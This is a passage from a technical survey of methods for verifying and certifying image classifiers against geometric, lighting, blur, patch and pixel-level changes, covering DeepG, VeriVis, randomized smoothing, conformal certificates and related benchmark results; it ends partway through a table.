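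$$A \ge 0.994 - 0.506\,t, \qquad B \ge -0.028 + 0.641\,t$$

Adding them gives $A + B \ge 0.966 + 0.135\,t$, so the margin is at least 0.166 over the whole range, without splitting. The fall in $A$ and the rise in $B$ now largely cancel, as they do in a real rotation.

### DeepG: fitting lines to samples

A real picture has too many pixels to work out such lines by hand. Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, automated the calculation in a tool called DeepG. In their example, one pixel of a rotated digit has the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44 at five sampled angles $\varphi$ between 0 and 45 degrees. DeepG fits the line closest to these points that does not go above any of them, which is $1.07 - 0.9\varphi$ with $\varphi$ in radians.

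The true curve may still dip below the line at angles between the samples. DeepG bounds how fast the gap between curve and line can change with the angle, then splits the range into smaller and smaller pieces until it has a reliable bound on the deepest dip, here 0.08. It lowers the line by that amount plus a tolerance of 0.02. The resulting line, $0.97 - 0.9\varphi$, stays at or below the curve for every angle in the range. DeepG does the same for upper lines and for all other pixels, and passes the lines to the verifier DeepPoly.

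Balunovic and colleagues compared DeepG with an earlier method that applies interval arithmetic to each step of the rotation formula. Both methods split the parameter range into the same pieces. The researchers also tried 100 random transformations of each picture. The percentages are based only on the pictures, out of 100 test pictures, that the network labelled correctly before any change.

| Data set and allowed changes | Random tests found a failure | Proved with intervals | Proved with DeepG |
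|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 0.0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST, shift up to 2 pixels in each direction | 1.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST, scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness together | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation and shear up to 2 (degrees and per cent) | 5.6% | 0.0% | 54.2% |

The CIFAR-10 rotation figures correspond to 74 pictures. Random testing found a failure for 8 of them and DeepG proved 65 safe, leaving one undecided. Random testing therefore missed at most one fragile picture when only the angle varied, although it has practically no chance of finding failures when 3,072 pixel values vary independently. A general framework such as NOMOS could run the same test if its user chose the angle, instead of the pixels, as the input. Much of the weakness of general frameworks on images therefore disappears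 when the user describes the change with a few parameters, but they still could only find failures, not prove that there are none.

Lighting changes alone are easier to handle than rotations. DeepG models them as $\alpha p + \beta$, where $p$ is the pixel value, $\alpha$ the contrast and $\beta$ the brightness. For a fixed picture this is linear in both parameters, so it needs no approximation until a pixel reaches pure black or white. Combining lighting changes with other transformations is harder because each added parameter multiplies the number of cases. The changes in the third row of the table are small (5% for scaling and contrast, 5 degrees for rotation and 0.01 for brightness), but splitting each of the four ranges into ten pieces gives 10,000 cases.

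Training also increases the share of pictures that can be proved robust here, with less loss of accuracy than for independent pixel changes. On MNIST digits shifted by up to two pixels, DeepG proved 12.0% of pictures robust for an ordinary network, 46.5% for one trained on shifted digits, and 77.0% for one that had also had adversarial training. The last network labelled 99.1% of unaltered digits correctly, slightly more than the ordinary one. The method also worked on a residual network with 312,000 units and 83.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. For rotations of up to 2 degrees, the verifier proved 91.1% of pictures robust using DeepG's lines, at an average of 528 seconds per picture, compared with 1.3% using intervals.

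### Finer pieces on a graphics processor

DeepG solves a separate optimisation problem for each pixel on a CPU. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) replaced these problems with direct formulas that a GPU can evaluate for all pixels at once. Their employers, Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to verify networks that detect runways. The new tool, Super-DeepG, takes 0.40 seconds per MNIST digit for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, compared with 211 seconds for DeepG. DeepG ran on an older CPU, so part of the 526-fold difference is due to hardware.

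This speed makes finer splitting practical. Super-DeepG verified 86 of 100 digits with 6-degree pieces and 98 with 1-degree pieces, which was every digit the network had classified correctly. The network was already robust on the 12 extra digits, but the bounds from the larger pieces were too loose to prove it.

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) presents PWL, a tool that bounds each pixel with several lines instead of one. With 6-degree pieces, PWL proved 91 of the digits, five more than Super-DeepG at the same piece size, but it relies on a mixed-integer solver that scales poorly to large networks. For now, many small pieces with simple lines seem the better choice when there is only one parameter.

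Splitting cannot replace the lines altogether. The tool FGV uses plain intervals and very narrow pieces. On a CIFAR-10 network without special training, it proved robustness to rotations of up to 10 degrees for 23% of pictures, using pieces of 0.00002 degrees. Pieces ten times narrower brought no improvement. Super-DeepG proved 65% with 1-degree pieces, and was faster. FGV does much better on networks trained for it. On one such network, both tools proved about 94% of MNIST digits, and FGV took 0.002 seconds per digit, compared with 0.17 for Super-DeepG.

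Larger pictures remain hard to verify. On a TinyImageNet classifier without geometric training, Cohen and colleagues proved robustness to rotations of up to 5 degrees for 18% of pictures. FGV reached 10% before it ran out of memory.

All these proofs assume bilinear interpolation. If the software that rotates the pictures uses another rule, it produces pictures outside the set that the verifier checked. A physical camera that tilts takes a new picture instead of interpolating the old one. The new picture has different noise and shows objects at the edges that the original did not.

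### VeriVis: checking every distinct picture

VeriVis, a tool from *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017), can prove robustness to rotation without computing bounds or using the network's weights. It assumes a different interpolation rule, in which software rounds each rotated point to the nearest pixel. As the angle grows, the picture changes only when some point crosses the halfway line between two pixels. VeriVis calculates the angle of each crossing, which gives a finite list of distinct pictures, and runs the classifier on all of them. If the label never changes, robustness holds for every angle in the range.

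In the tilted-line example, this rule keeps $A$ white until the end of the range, while $B$ jumps from black to white at about 24.3 degrees. Two model runs are therefore enough to check these two pixels. Under bilinear interpolation, both pixels are grey at that angle, so a proof under one rule does not apply to the other. Balunovic and colleagues make the same distinction, since their set of pictures is infinite and cannot be listed.

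VeriVis supports twelve properties. The table gives the range tested for each and the largest number of distinct pictures for a 224 by 224 pixel input.

| Change | Range tested | Distinct pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Average blur | filter width 2 to 10 | 9 |
| Median blur | filter width 2 to 10 | 4 |
| Erosion (darkest neighbour) | filter width 2 to 5 | 4 |
| Dilation (brightest neighbour) | filter width 2 to 5 | 4 |
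| Contrast | factor 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 |
| Brightness | −100 to 100 steps | 200 |
| Covering with a fixed mask | every position | 33,856 |
| Rotation | −2° to 2° | 95,496 |
| Shear | −0.01 to 0.01 | 250,000 |
| Scaling | 0.99 to 1.01 | 244,036 |
| Shift | −10 to 10 pixels | 400 |
| Reflection | horizontal, vertical, both | 3 |

The time per picture depends almost entirely on this count. For VGG-19, a large classifier, the time ranged from 1.1 seconds for reflection to about half an hour for shear. Combining changes multiplies their counts, so brightness, shift and average blur together require up to 720,000 runs.

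In 2017 experiments, VeriVis found violations in all 15 systems tested, including six ImageNet classifiers and the image-recognition services of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. On the five services, between 25 and 101 of the 200 brightness levels changed the answer for an average picture. No white-box verifier could have checked these services. Rotation was not tested on them because each query cost a tenth of a cent, and checking rotation by up to 2 degrees would have cost about $95 per picture.

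The paper reports that VeriVis could verify an average of 31.7% of test images for one network, MobileNet, across four properties: median blur, erosion, dilation and reflection. Each proof required checking only three or four altered images, so verification was feasible for 100,000 test images. MobileNet labelled 70.7% of the unaltered images correctly, and more than half of those images failed verification. Some of the changes are severe, however. Reflection includes turning the image upside down, and a buyer might not mind a classifier that fails on that.

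VeriVis also found up to 64.8 times as many violations as a gradient search. This comparison covered only brightness, which has 200 levels to try, and it counted every failing level of the same picture separately, although an attacker needs only one. When there are so few values, it makes sense to try them all instead of using a gradient search, particularly since the failing brightness levels followed no obvious pattern. Testing only the darkest and brightest versions would have missed many of them. The result does not extend to changes across thousands of independent pixels, which have too many combinations to enumerate.

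VeriVis is the clearest example of how an assumption about the input can turn testing into proof. It accepts any program as the classifier, as MLCheck and NOMOS do, and only its list of pictures is specialised. If the rounding assumption fails, its results are no longer a proof, but they are still ordinary test results from a very thorough set of samples.

### Cameras that move

Turning a flat picture is a crude model of a moving camera, because perspective makes nearer parts of a scene grow and farther parts shrink. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended the method of fitted lines to perspective. For a flat surface, a camera movement takes the point $(u, v)$ in the old picture to a point in the new one whose horizontal position is

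$$u' = \frac{H_{11}u + H_{12}v + H_{13}}{H_{31}u + H_{32}v + H_{33}}$$

The formula for the vertical position has the same form. The numbers $H$ depend on how the camera has moved and turned, and the division produces the perspective effect. If the picture is only rotated, the denominator is 1.

The formula requires that the scene is flat (such as a road sign or a runway), that the lens distortion is known, and that no object hides part of the surface as the viewpoint changes. A lamp post in front of the sign shifts against the background as the camera moves sideways, so the proof does not cover the resulting pictures. If the camera only turns on the spot, the formula holds even when the scene is not flat.

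Durand and colleagues checked 100 pictures from each of three data sets, using networks from earlier editions of VNN-COMP. For camera turns of up to 5 degrees, they proved these shares:

| Camera turn | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| about the viewing direction (roll) | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| up or down (pitch) | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| left or right (yaw) | 25% | 7% | 0% |

They also tested a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. Only 16% of its test pictures were provably safe when the camera moved by up to 10 centimetres, which is much less than an aircraft on approach travels between two video frames. Only 1% were provably safe when the camera turned by up to 1 degree.

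Durand and colleagues interpret these results as weaknesses of the networks, but the evidence doesn't support going that far. The lines they use as bounds enclose more pictures than the camera can produce, so a proof may be missing only because the bounds are loose. On MNIST, the share of digits with a proof fell from 76% for a yaw of 1 degree to 25% for 5 degrees and 0% for 10. Some of that drop probably comes from covering a wide range at once, since using finer pieces was enough to raise Super-DeepG's result from 86 digits to 98. Running the networks on a few hundred real camera angles per picture would show how many of the failed proofs reflect real weaknesses.

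When a camera turns, part of the new view lies outside the old picture, and the software has to fill it in. The choice of filling can also affect how many proofs succeed. For yaw of up to 2.5 degrees on CIFAR-10, Durand and colleagues completed the proof for 34% of pictures with black filling and 42% with a mirror image of the border. At 5 degrees the figures were 7% and 9%, and on the traffic signs the choice made no difference.

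Indoor scenes are rarely flat, so MetaRoom, a VNN-COMP benchmark, uses a three-dimensional model. According to Ladner and colleagues, its designers used a dense cloud of points measured in a room to compute what a camera would see from slightly different positions. They recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel over the whole camera movement and gave the verifier those ranges. The colour images are 32 by 56 pixels, and the classifiers distinguish 20 kinds of object.

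This construction works with any standard verifier, because the query is an ordinary box. However, it discards the relationship between the pixels, as in the first attempt at the tilted line. That probably helps explain why the movements covered are so small, for example 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) or 0.00025 degrees, which is less than a robot's camera moves in practice. The proofs also depend on the point cloud, so they no longer hold if someone has moved a chair since the scan.

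### Learned changes, blur and noise

Nobody has an exact formula for snow, wear or bad weather. The distribution-shift benchmark in VNN-COMP gets around this by using a second neural network to draw the altered pictures. This generative model $G$ takes a clean digit $x$ and a short list of numbers $z$, called latent variables, which control the kind and strength of the change. The benchmark joins $G$ to the classifier $F$ and asks whether

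$$F(G(x, z)) = y \quad \text{for every } z \text{ close to } \bar z$$

where $y$ is the correct digit and $\bar z$ is a typical change, as estimated by another network. The joined model is just a longer neural network, so an ordinary verifier can handle it, and it needs to split only the few latent variables.

Here the proof depends on how well $G$ has learned. $G$ may be unable to generate some altered digits that occur in reality, which the proof then leaves out. It may also generate shapes that are no longer digits, and a classifier's failure on those would mean little. The change in the benchmark is a shear, for which DeepG could use an exact formula, so the task is best seen as a trial run for effects that have no such formula.

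Blur lies between these cases, because its form is known but its details often are not. A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, using the same weights across the picture. Duong, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, use the term "structural robustness" for robustness to coordinated changes like this. Checks that change each pixel independently do not capture it. For a fixed picture, every blurred pixel is a linear function of the weights, so a verifier can take the nine weights of a 3 by 3 blur as its input and treat the blur as an extra linear layer at the start of the network.

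Real pictures can be blurred and noisy at once. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriDou, which combines blur-like distortion with independent noise in each pixel and does not limit the distortion to a few predefined patterns. For motion blur in various directions, the paper's supplement lists 156 to 185 proofs of safety when the blur has to follow a fixed pattern, but only 53 to 126 under the combined changes. Looser bounds cannot fully explain the drop, because VeriDou also found more counterexamples under the combined changes. Some pictures that passed the narrower check can therefore be misclassified under changes that it left out.

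### Covered and altered patches

A sticker on a road sign completely changes a small area and leaves the rest as it was. VeriVis can check a mask with fixed content by trying it in every position. Its 2017 tests tried 33,856 positions on 224 by 224 pixel images, which implies a mask 41 pixels wide. Across the six ImageNet classifiers, an average of 3% to 14% of the positions changed the answer.

However, an attacker can print anything on a sticker, so it is impossible to list every patch. Even a patch of 5 by 5 pixels has 75 colour values, each with 256 levels. A bound-propagation verifier can instead let those 75 values range from 0 to 1 and hold all others fixed. A 32 by 32 picture has 784 positions for such a patch, so the tool needs 784 separate proofs. Assuming that the altered pixels lie together greatly reduces the number of cases. *FocusBranch* covers changes to scattered pixels,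 and there are about $10^{50}$ ways to choose 25 scattered pixels in the same picture.

Other certification methods change how the classifier is used and need no access to its weights. One design separately classifies 32 overlapping vertical strips of the picture, each four columns wide, with strips at the right edge continuing on the left. Each strip's label counts as one vote. A patch five pixels wide can touch at most $5 + 4 - 1 = 8$ strips. At worst, all eight votes switch from the leading class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 16. If the vote is 25 to 7, the lead is 18, so no patch of that width can change the result, whatever its content. The drawback is that the classifier has to identify the object from only an eighth of the picture for each vote.

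The guarantee weakens quickly if there are more patches than the designer assumed. Two patches of that width can touch 16 strips and remove a lead of 32 votes, so even a unanimous vote no longer guarantees the prediction.

Another design keeps most of the picture visible. It uses a set of masks large enough, and close enough together, that at least one covers the patch wherever it is. Suppose the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. On an altered picture, it then gives the correct label whenever the covering mask is applied, alone or with any second mask. A mask that leaves the patch visible may lead to a wrong label, but adding the covering mask corrects it. When the labels under single masks disagree, the system can therefore accept a minority label only if it stays the same under every second mask, and otherwise use the majority label. With 36 masks,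 certifying a picture takes 666 model runs, one for each mask alone and one for each pair. The method works with any classifier, but the guarantee no longer applies if the patch is larger than the designer assumed, because part of it may remain visible under every mask.

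## Statistical certificates from classifying noisy copies

Voting can protect a classifier against small changes spread over the whole picture, as well as against stickers. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the picture and certifies a radius within which changes to the picture don't alter the result. It doesn't need the classifier's weights, so a worst-case guarantee is possible with only black-box access.

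### From votes to a radius

If $f$ is the original classifier, the smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give under noise:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x + e) = c\big), \qquad e \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The expression on the right means that every pixel value gets its own random change, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* uses sampling:

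1. A program classifies 100 noisy copies and takes the most frequent label as its candidate.
2. It classifies 100,000 fresh copies and counts how many get that label. The first 100 cannot count again, because they helped to choose the label.
3. From the count, it calculates a lower limit $p_A$ on the label's true probability, at 99.9% confidence.
4. If $p_A$ is above one half, the program converts it into a radius. Otherwise it abstains.

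The conversion uses the formula

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $p_B$ is an upper limit on the probability of any other label. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left, so it is 0 for $p = 0.5$ and 1.28 for $p = 0.9$. Programs usually set $p_B$ to $1 - p_A$, the highest probability another label could have, which simplifies the formula to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $p_A = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is 0.64.

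This shortcut is useless when no label has half the votes, as *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out. If the leading label has 45% of them and the runner-up 5%, the full formula still gives a radius of 0.38.

### Why the majority holds

Suppose the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat", and an attacker then changes the picture by $\delta$. The copies of the new picture form the same cloud of points, shifted by $\delta$, which overlaps the original cloud. The attack works best if the classifier gives other labels where the shift adds the most copies, which is on the far side of the cloud in the direction of $\delta$. The worst possible classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, with "cat" on the near side. Since 90% of the original cloud lies on that side, the boundary is 0.64 from the original picture.

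For this worst classifier, the share of "cat" votes after the change is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

A change of length 0.3 lowers the share of "cat" votes from 90% to 75%, and a change of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%. Any other classifier that starts at 90% keeps at least as many "cat" votes under the same change, so the radius holds for all of them, however large or irregular they are. $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because the flat-boundary classifier changes its majority label just beyond this one.

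The smoothed classifier's vote shares can only change gradually from one picture to the next, at a rate limited by $\sigma$, so measuring them at one picture also bounds them at nearby pictures. Sampling the original classifier could not give such a guarantee, because its label might change abruptly between two samples.

A unanimous vote gives the largest radius. If the label's true probability $p_A$ were below 0.99993, the chance of all 100,000 copies getting that label, $p_A^{100000}$, would be below 0.1%. So $p_A$ is at least 0.99993 at 99.9% confidence, and $\sigma = 0.5$ gives a radius of $0.5 \times 3.81$, or about 1.9. The radius grows very slowly with the number of copies. Ten thousand unanimous copies give $3.2\sigma$, a million give $4.3\sigma$, and $5\sigma$ would take about 24 million.

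This radius limits the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. A length of 1.0 is enough to turn one value from black to white, or to move 1,000 values by eight brightness steps each. Moving all $d$ values by $\varepsilon$ produces a length of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, so a radius $R$ covers every change that moves each value by at most $R/\sqrt{d}$. For a radius of 1.9, this limit is 0.034 (almost nine brightness steps) with 3,072 inputs and 0.005 (just over one step) with 150,528 inputs.

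### Limits on per-pixel changes

Other kinds of noise cannot do much better. Kumar, Levine and colleagues prove this in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) by considering a classifier that compares the sum of all pixel values with a threshold. Independent noise typically moves the sum by $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, because increases and decreases mostly cancel, whereas an attacker who brightens every pixel by $\varepsilon$ moves it by $\varepsilon d$. The attacker therefore overcomes the noise once $\varepsilon$ exceeds a small multiple of $\sigma/\sqrt{d}$. The same cancellation makes random testing weak on large images.

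For a family of distributions that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise, Kumar and colleagues limit the per-pixel radius to

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{d}}\left(\sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{1-p_1}} + \sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{p_2}}\right)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two leading labels. With the probabilities from the unanimous vote above, this comes to about $12\sigma/\sqrt{d}$, roughly three times what Gaussian noise already certifies. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) extends the limit to every smoothing method that uses only the leading label's probability. None of them can certify useful accuracy at per-pixel radii beyond the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Methods that collect more information about the classifier could escape this limit, but the one that the paper discusses is 100 times slower.

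All of these limits are proportional to $\sigma$, so more noise would help if the classifier could tolerate it. Classifiers can tolerate more noise in larger pictures because shrinking a picture averages the noise out. Going from 224 by 224 pixels to 56 by 56, for example, averages 16 pixels into one and reduces the noise to a quarter. If $\sigma$ can therefore grow in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, the per-pixel radius does not shrink as pictures get larger, although the classifier loses fine detail. The 2019 experiments in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* fit this argument. With the same range of noise levels, 37% of ImageNet pictures passed at radius 1.0, compared with 22% for CIFAR-10, even though ImageNet has 100 times as many classes.

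The size of the guarantee is still limited. To guarantee robustness to changes of 8/255 per pixel with 150,528 inputs and 100,000 copies, $\sigma$ would have to be about 3.2, more than three times the distance from black to white, and little of the picture would remain recognisable. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) also shows that the noise can swamp a class that occupies only a narrow region of the input space, so its certified radius first grows with $\sigma$ and then falls to zero.

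Some papers report that the Euclidean radius also shrinks with dimension. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper limit of $5/\sqrt{d}$ times a distance that depends on the typical length of the noise. But for Gaussian noise that length is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so the factors of $\sqrt{d}$ cancel and the limit is roughly $5\sigma$ for an image of any size.

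### ImageNet results from 2019 to 2026

A smoothed classifier can only do well if the original classifier does well on noisy pictures, and classifiers trained on clean pictures do badly on them. The classifier in the 2019 experiments was therefore trained on noisy pictures. This gave a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 on ImageNet, where smoothing was the only certified method that worked at the time. The smoothed classifier labelled 67% of unaltered pictures correctly.

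*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoids retraining by placing a second network, a denoiser, in front of an existing classifier. The theorem makes no assumptions about $f$, so it also covers a denoiser followed by a classifier, and the certificate needs no new proof. In principle, a customer could therefore certify an image-recognition service bought online. However, the early denoisers were poor, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was only 33%.

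Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, already contained much better denoisers. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, took a public diffusion model and found the step in its schedule where the noise level matches $\sigma$. They ran the denoiser once at that step and passed the result to a public classifier. Running the remaining steps as well made the classifier less accurate. They suggest that repeated denoising can only destroy information about the original, since each step adds a little fresh noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) likewise attributes higher variance to extra steps.

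Even a good denoiser sometimes invents details. Jang (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, used the classifier's confidence to spot images where this had happened and left them out of further training. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, instead searched for noise that makes the denoiser's output confuse the classifier, and trained the classifier on that output.

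| ImageNet certified accuracy at Euclidean radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Best earlier results listed by Carlini and colleagues | 57.0% | 44.6% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

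Carlini and colleagues write that they beat the earlier methods up to radius 2.0, but their table shows one of those methods slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0. Part of the large gain at 0.5 probably comes from a stronger classifier and its extra training data. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 pictures, so the margin of error on their 74% is almost nine points either way, and the lead over 71.1% could be due to chance. The improvement at radius 3.0 is more convincing. In their own comparison, their method certified 29% of pictures, while a fine-tuned version of the 2022 method certified 22%.

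A single noise level suits some pictures better than others. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use one smoothed network to choose $\sigma$ for each picture and another to classify it. The certificate remains valid if $\sigma$ stays the same throughout the certified region, and the first network's radius guarantees this. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii. On CIFAR-10, the method adds about 60% to the computation. On ImageNet, they report advantages of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% over earlier work at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

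Many papers also report the average certified radius, which can be misleading. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a trivial classifier can make it arbitrarily large. For example, a classifier that labels every image "cat" gets a unanimous vote, so its radius on cat pictures grows without limit as $\sigma$ increases.

These results look weaker next to the per-pixel radii of the earlier sections. On an ImageNet picture, a Euclidean radius of 0.5 lets every pixel value change by only a third of a brightness step, and a radius of 3.0 allows about two steps. The 0.5 radius still covers one-step changes to as many as 16,256 of the 150,528 values. But the ImageNet ranking on RobustBench allows four steps per value, which would require a radius of about 6.1.

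CIFAR-10 allows a rough comparison with the deterministic proofs. A per-pixel change of 2/255 has a Euclidean length of at most 0.43, so a certificate at 0.5 covers it. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of pictures at 0.5, using a smoothed classifier with 91.2% ordinary accuracy. The network trained for α,β-CROWN had 66.04% certified accuracy at 2/255 but only 83.54% ordinary accuracy. Smoothing therefore gave up much less ordinary accuracy, although it used pretrained models and its guarantees carry a small chance of error. Covering 8/255 requires a length of 1.74, and smoothing's certified accuracy had already dropped to 35.5% at 1.0. α,β-CROWN proved the same percentage at the full 8/255, so deterministic proofs do better there.

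Smoothing is no longer the only certified method that works on ImageNet. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks with one to two billion weights whose layers cannot increase the distance between two inputs. A change to the picture can then change the scores only by a limited amount, so the margin gives a Euclidean radius without sampling. At radius 1.0, they improved on earlier networks of this type by up to 8%. However, the method requires a specially designed network, so it cannot certify an existing one.

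### What the vote takes to run

Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds in the 2019 experiments. *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for the 50,000 pictures in the standard test at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Based on the 825 noisy copies per second that Carlini and colleagues report, certifying one CIFAR-10 picture with diffusion takes about two minutes.

The owner also has to deploy the vote, because the certificate doesn't protect the original classifier. Daily use needs fewer copies than certification. In the 2019 experiments, a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of ImageNet pictures because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker may also be able to force abstentions by moving a picture close to the edge of its certified region, where the vote is nearly tied. Online services in the VeriVis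 tests charged a tenth of a cent per query. At that price, a certificate from 100,000 copies would cost $100, and a prediction from 100 copies would cost ten cents.

Several methods from 2026 aim to reduce this computation. *RRISE* trains a model to estimate the radius, so a new image does not need thousands of runs. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* uses features from a pretrained network and is 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion methods.

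*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network, and reports a nearly tenfold speed-up. It also reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes whose absolute values add up to 3.0, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method. Such a large jump calls for caution. The calculation certifies the real network only if the method also bounds the approximation's error. The linear approximation also requires gradients, so the method needs more than black-box access to the network.

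Basic smoothing accepts as wide a range of models as MLCheck, but it checks only one property. It also suits images much better than tables of personal data. Neighbouring pixels carry largely the same information, so an object can stay recognisable under heavy noise, whereas a loan application lists the applicant's income only once. Diffusion denoisers make further use of this redundancy because they have learned what images normally look like.

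### Conformal certificates for the original network

Some tools leave the classifier unchanged but give a weaker guarantee. NNV, the star-set verifier, now includes a mode based on conformal inference, a statistical method that uses a sample of past errors to bound future ones. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The user chooses a probability distribution over the allowed images, such as equal probability for every change within the perturbation radius. The tool then builds a simpler function that approximates the network, and computes a set containing all of that function's possible outputs. Next, it draws new images from the distribution and measures how far the network's outputs differ from the approximation's. It enlarges the set by one of the largest measured errors and checks whether the enlarged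 set contains any forbidden output.

The resulting guarantee in *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) is that, with at least 99.9% confidence, at least 99.9% of pictures drawn from the chosen distribution produce outputs inside the set. The first figure allows for an unlucky sample, and the second for pictures whose outputs fall outside the set. If the tool enlarged the set by the largest error, 6,905 fresh pictures would be enough, because $0.999^{6905}$ is just under 0.001. NNV3 uses the second-largest error instead, which requires 9,230 pictures. Neither sample size depends on the size of the picture or the network.

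Tumlin and colleagues tried the method on TinyYOLO, a network that locates objects in pictures. They randomly selected three of the 72 properties in a competition benchmark, and NNV3 confirmed each one in about two minutes. This shows that the method can run on such a network, but three properties are too few to estimate how often it succeeds.

Unlike a smoothing certificate, a conformal certificate can be correct even when counterexamples exist, as long as they make up less than 0.1% of the distribution. In the weighted-sum example from the theory section, with 3,072 pixel values, more than 99.9% of the allowed pictures would be safe, but a gradient attack would find a failure in one step.

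The choice of imitation affects how likely the tool is to detect such a failure. NNV's original method trains a small ReLU network and computes its possible outputs over the entire allowed region, so a faithful imitation would reproduce the dangerous outputs even if no sample had reached them. But this method ran out of time or memory when whole pictures could change. Hashemi and colleagues instead enclose sampled outputs in a convex shape and move any output that falls outside back into it. Their version handles large pictures and needs no training, but it reflects only the outputs that sampling has reached.

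For a single yes-or-no property, 6,905 ordinary random tests without a failure support the same statement with less effort. The conformal method is more useful when the network has many outputs, as in segmentation, where the network labels every pixel. The conformal set covers all the outputs together, whereas separate 99.9% statements about each of 1,000 pixels would allow a combined failure rate of up to 100%. MLCheck also analyses an imitation of the model, but unlike the conformal method, it does not measure how much a "no violation found" result can be trusted on the original.

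According to Ladner and colleagues, conformal inference is also available in n2v, a Python successor to NNV that entered the competition in 2026. SobolBox, another entrant, treats the network as a black box with up to 21,201 inputs and searches for its most extreme outputs. If none of them violates the property, it may report that the property holds. Its description calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound" and gives no probability for them.

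The competition's scoring rules have no separate category for statistical answers. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so declaring properties proved raises a tool's expected score if more than 15 in 16 such answers are right. The organisers can penalise a false "proved" only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, and the other tools may also miss failures that are too rare for sampling to find.

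## Studies of realistic images and of use in practice

Verifiers, attacks and certificates all deal with changes defined in advance, such as eight brightness steps per pixel or a 10-degree rotation. The owner of a classifier wants to know about mistakes on the images it will be given in use. Good results on the predefined changes may not help with this, because a person may not consider a reported counterexample a mistake, and a proved property may leave out the changes that matter.

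### Counterexamples that are not mistakes

Local robustness assumes that every picture within the radius still shows the same thing. That is usually true of small changes, but an untidy handwritten 0 can be only a few grey pixels away from a 6. In a 2025 workshop paper, *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues measured how often this leads to false positives. They ran α,β-CROWN on three MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks from VNN-COMP, with about 1,000 pictures per network and a radius of 0.03 (nearly eight brightness steps). On MNIST they also tried 0.05. A counterexample counted as a false positive if an expert would accept the network's new label for the altered picture.

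To avoid having an expert inspect thousands of pictures, the researchers used other networks to determine which labels were acceptable, nine for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10. They counted a label as acceptable if about 30% of these networks produced it. They then checked the results by hand for one network from each data set, at a radius of 0.03.

| | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
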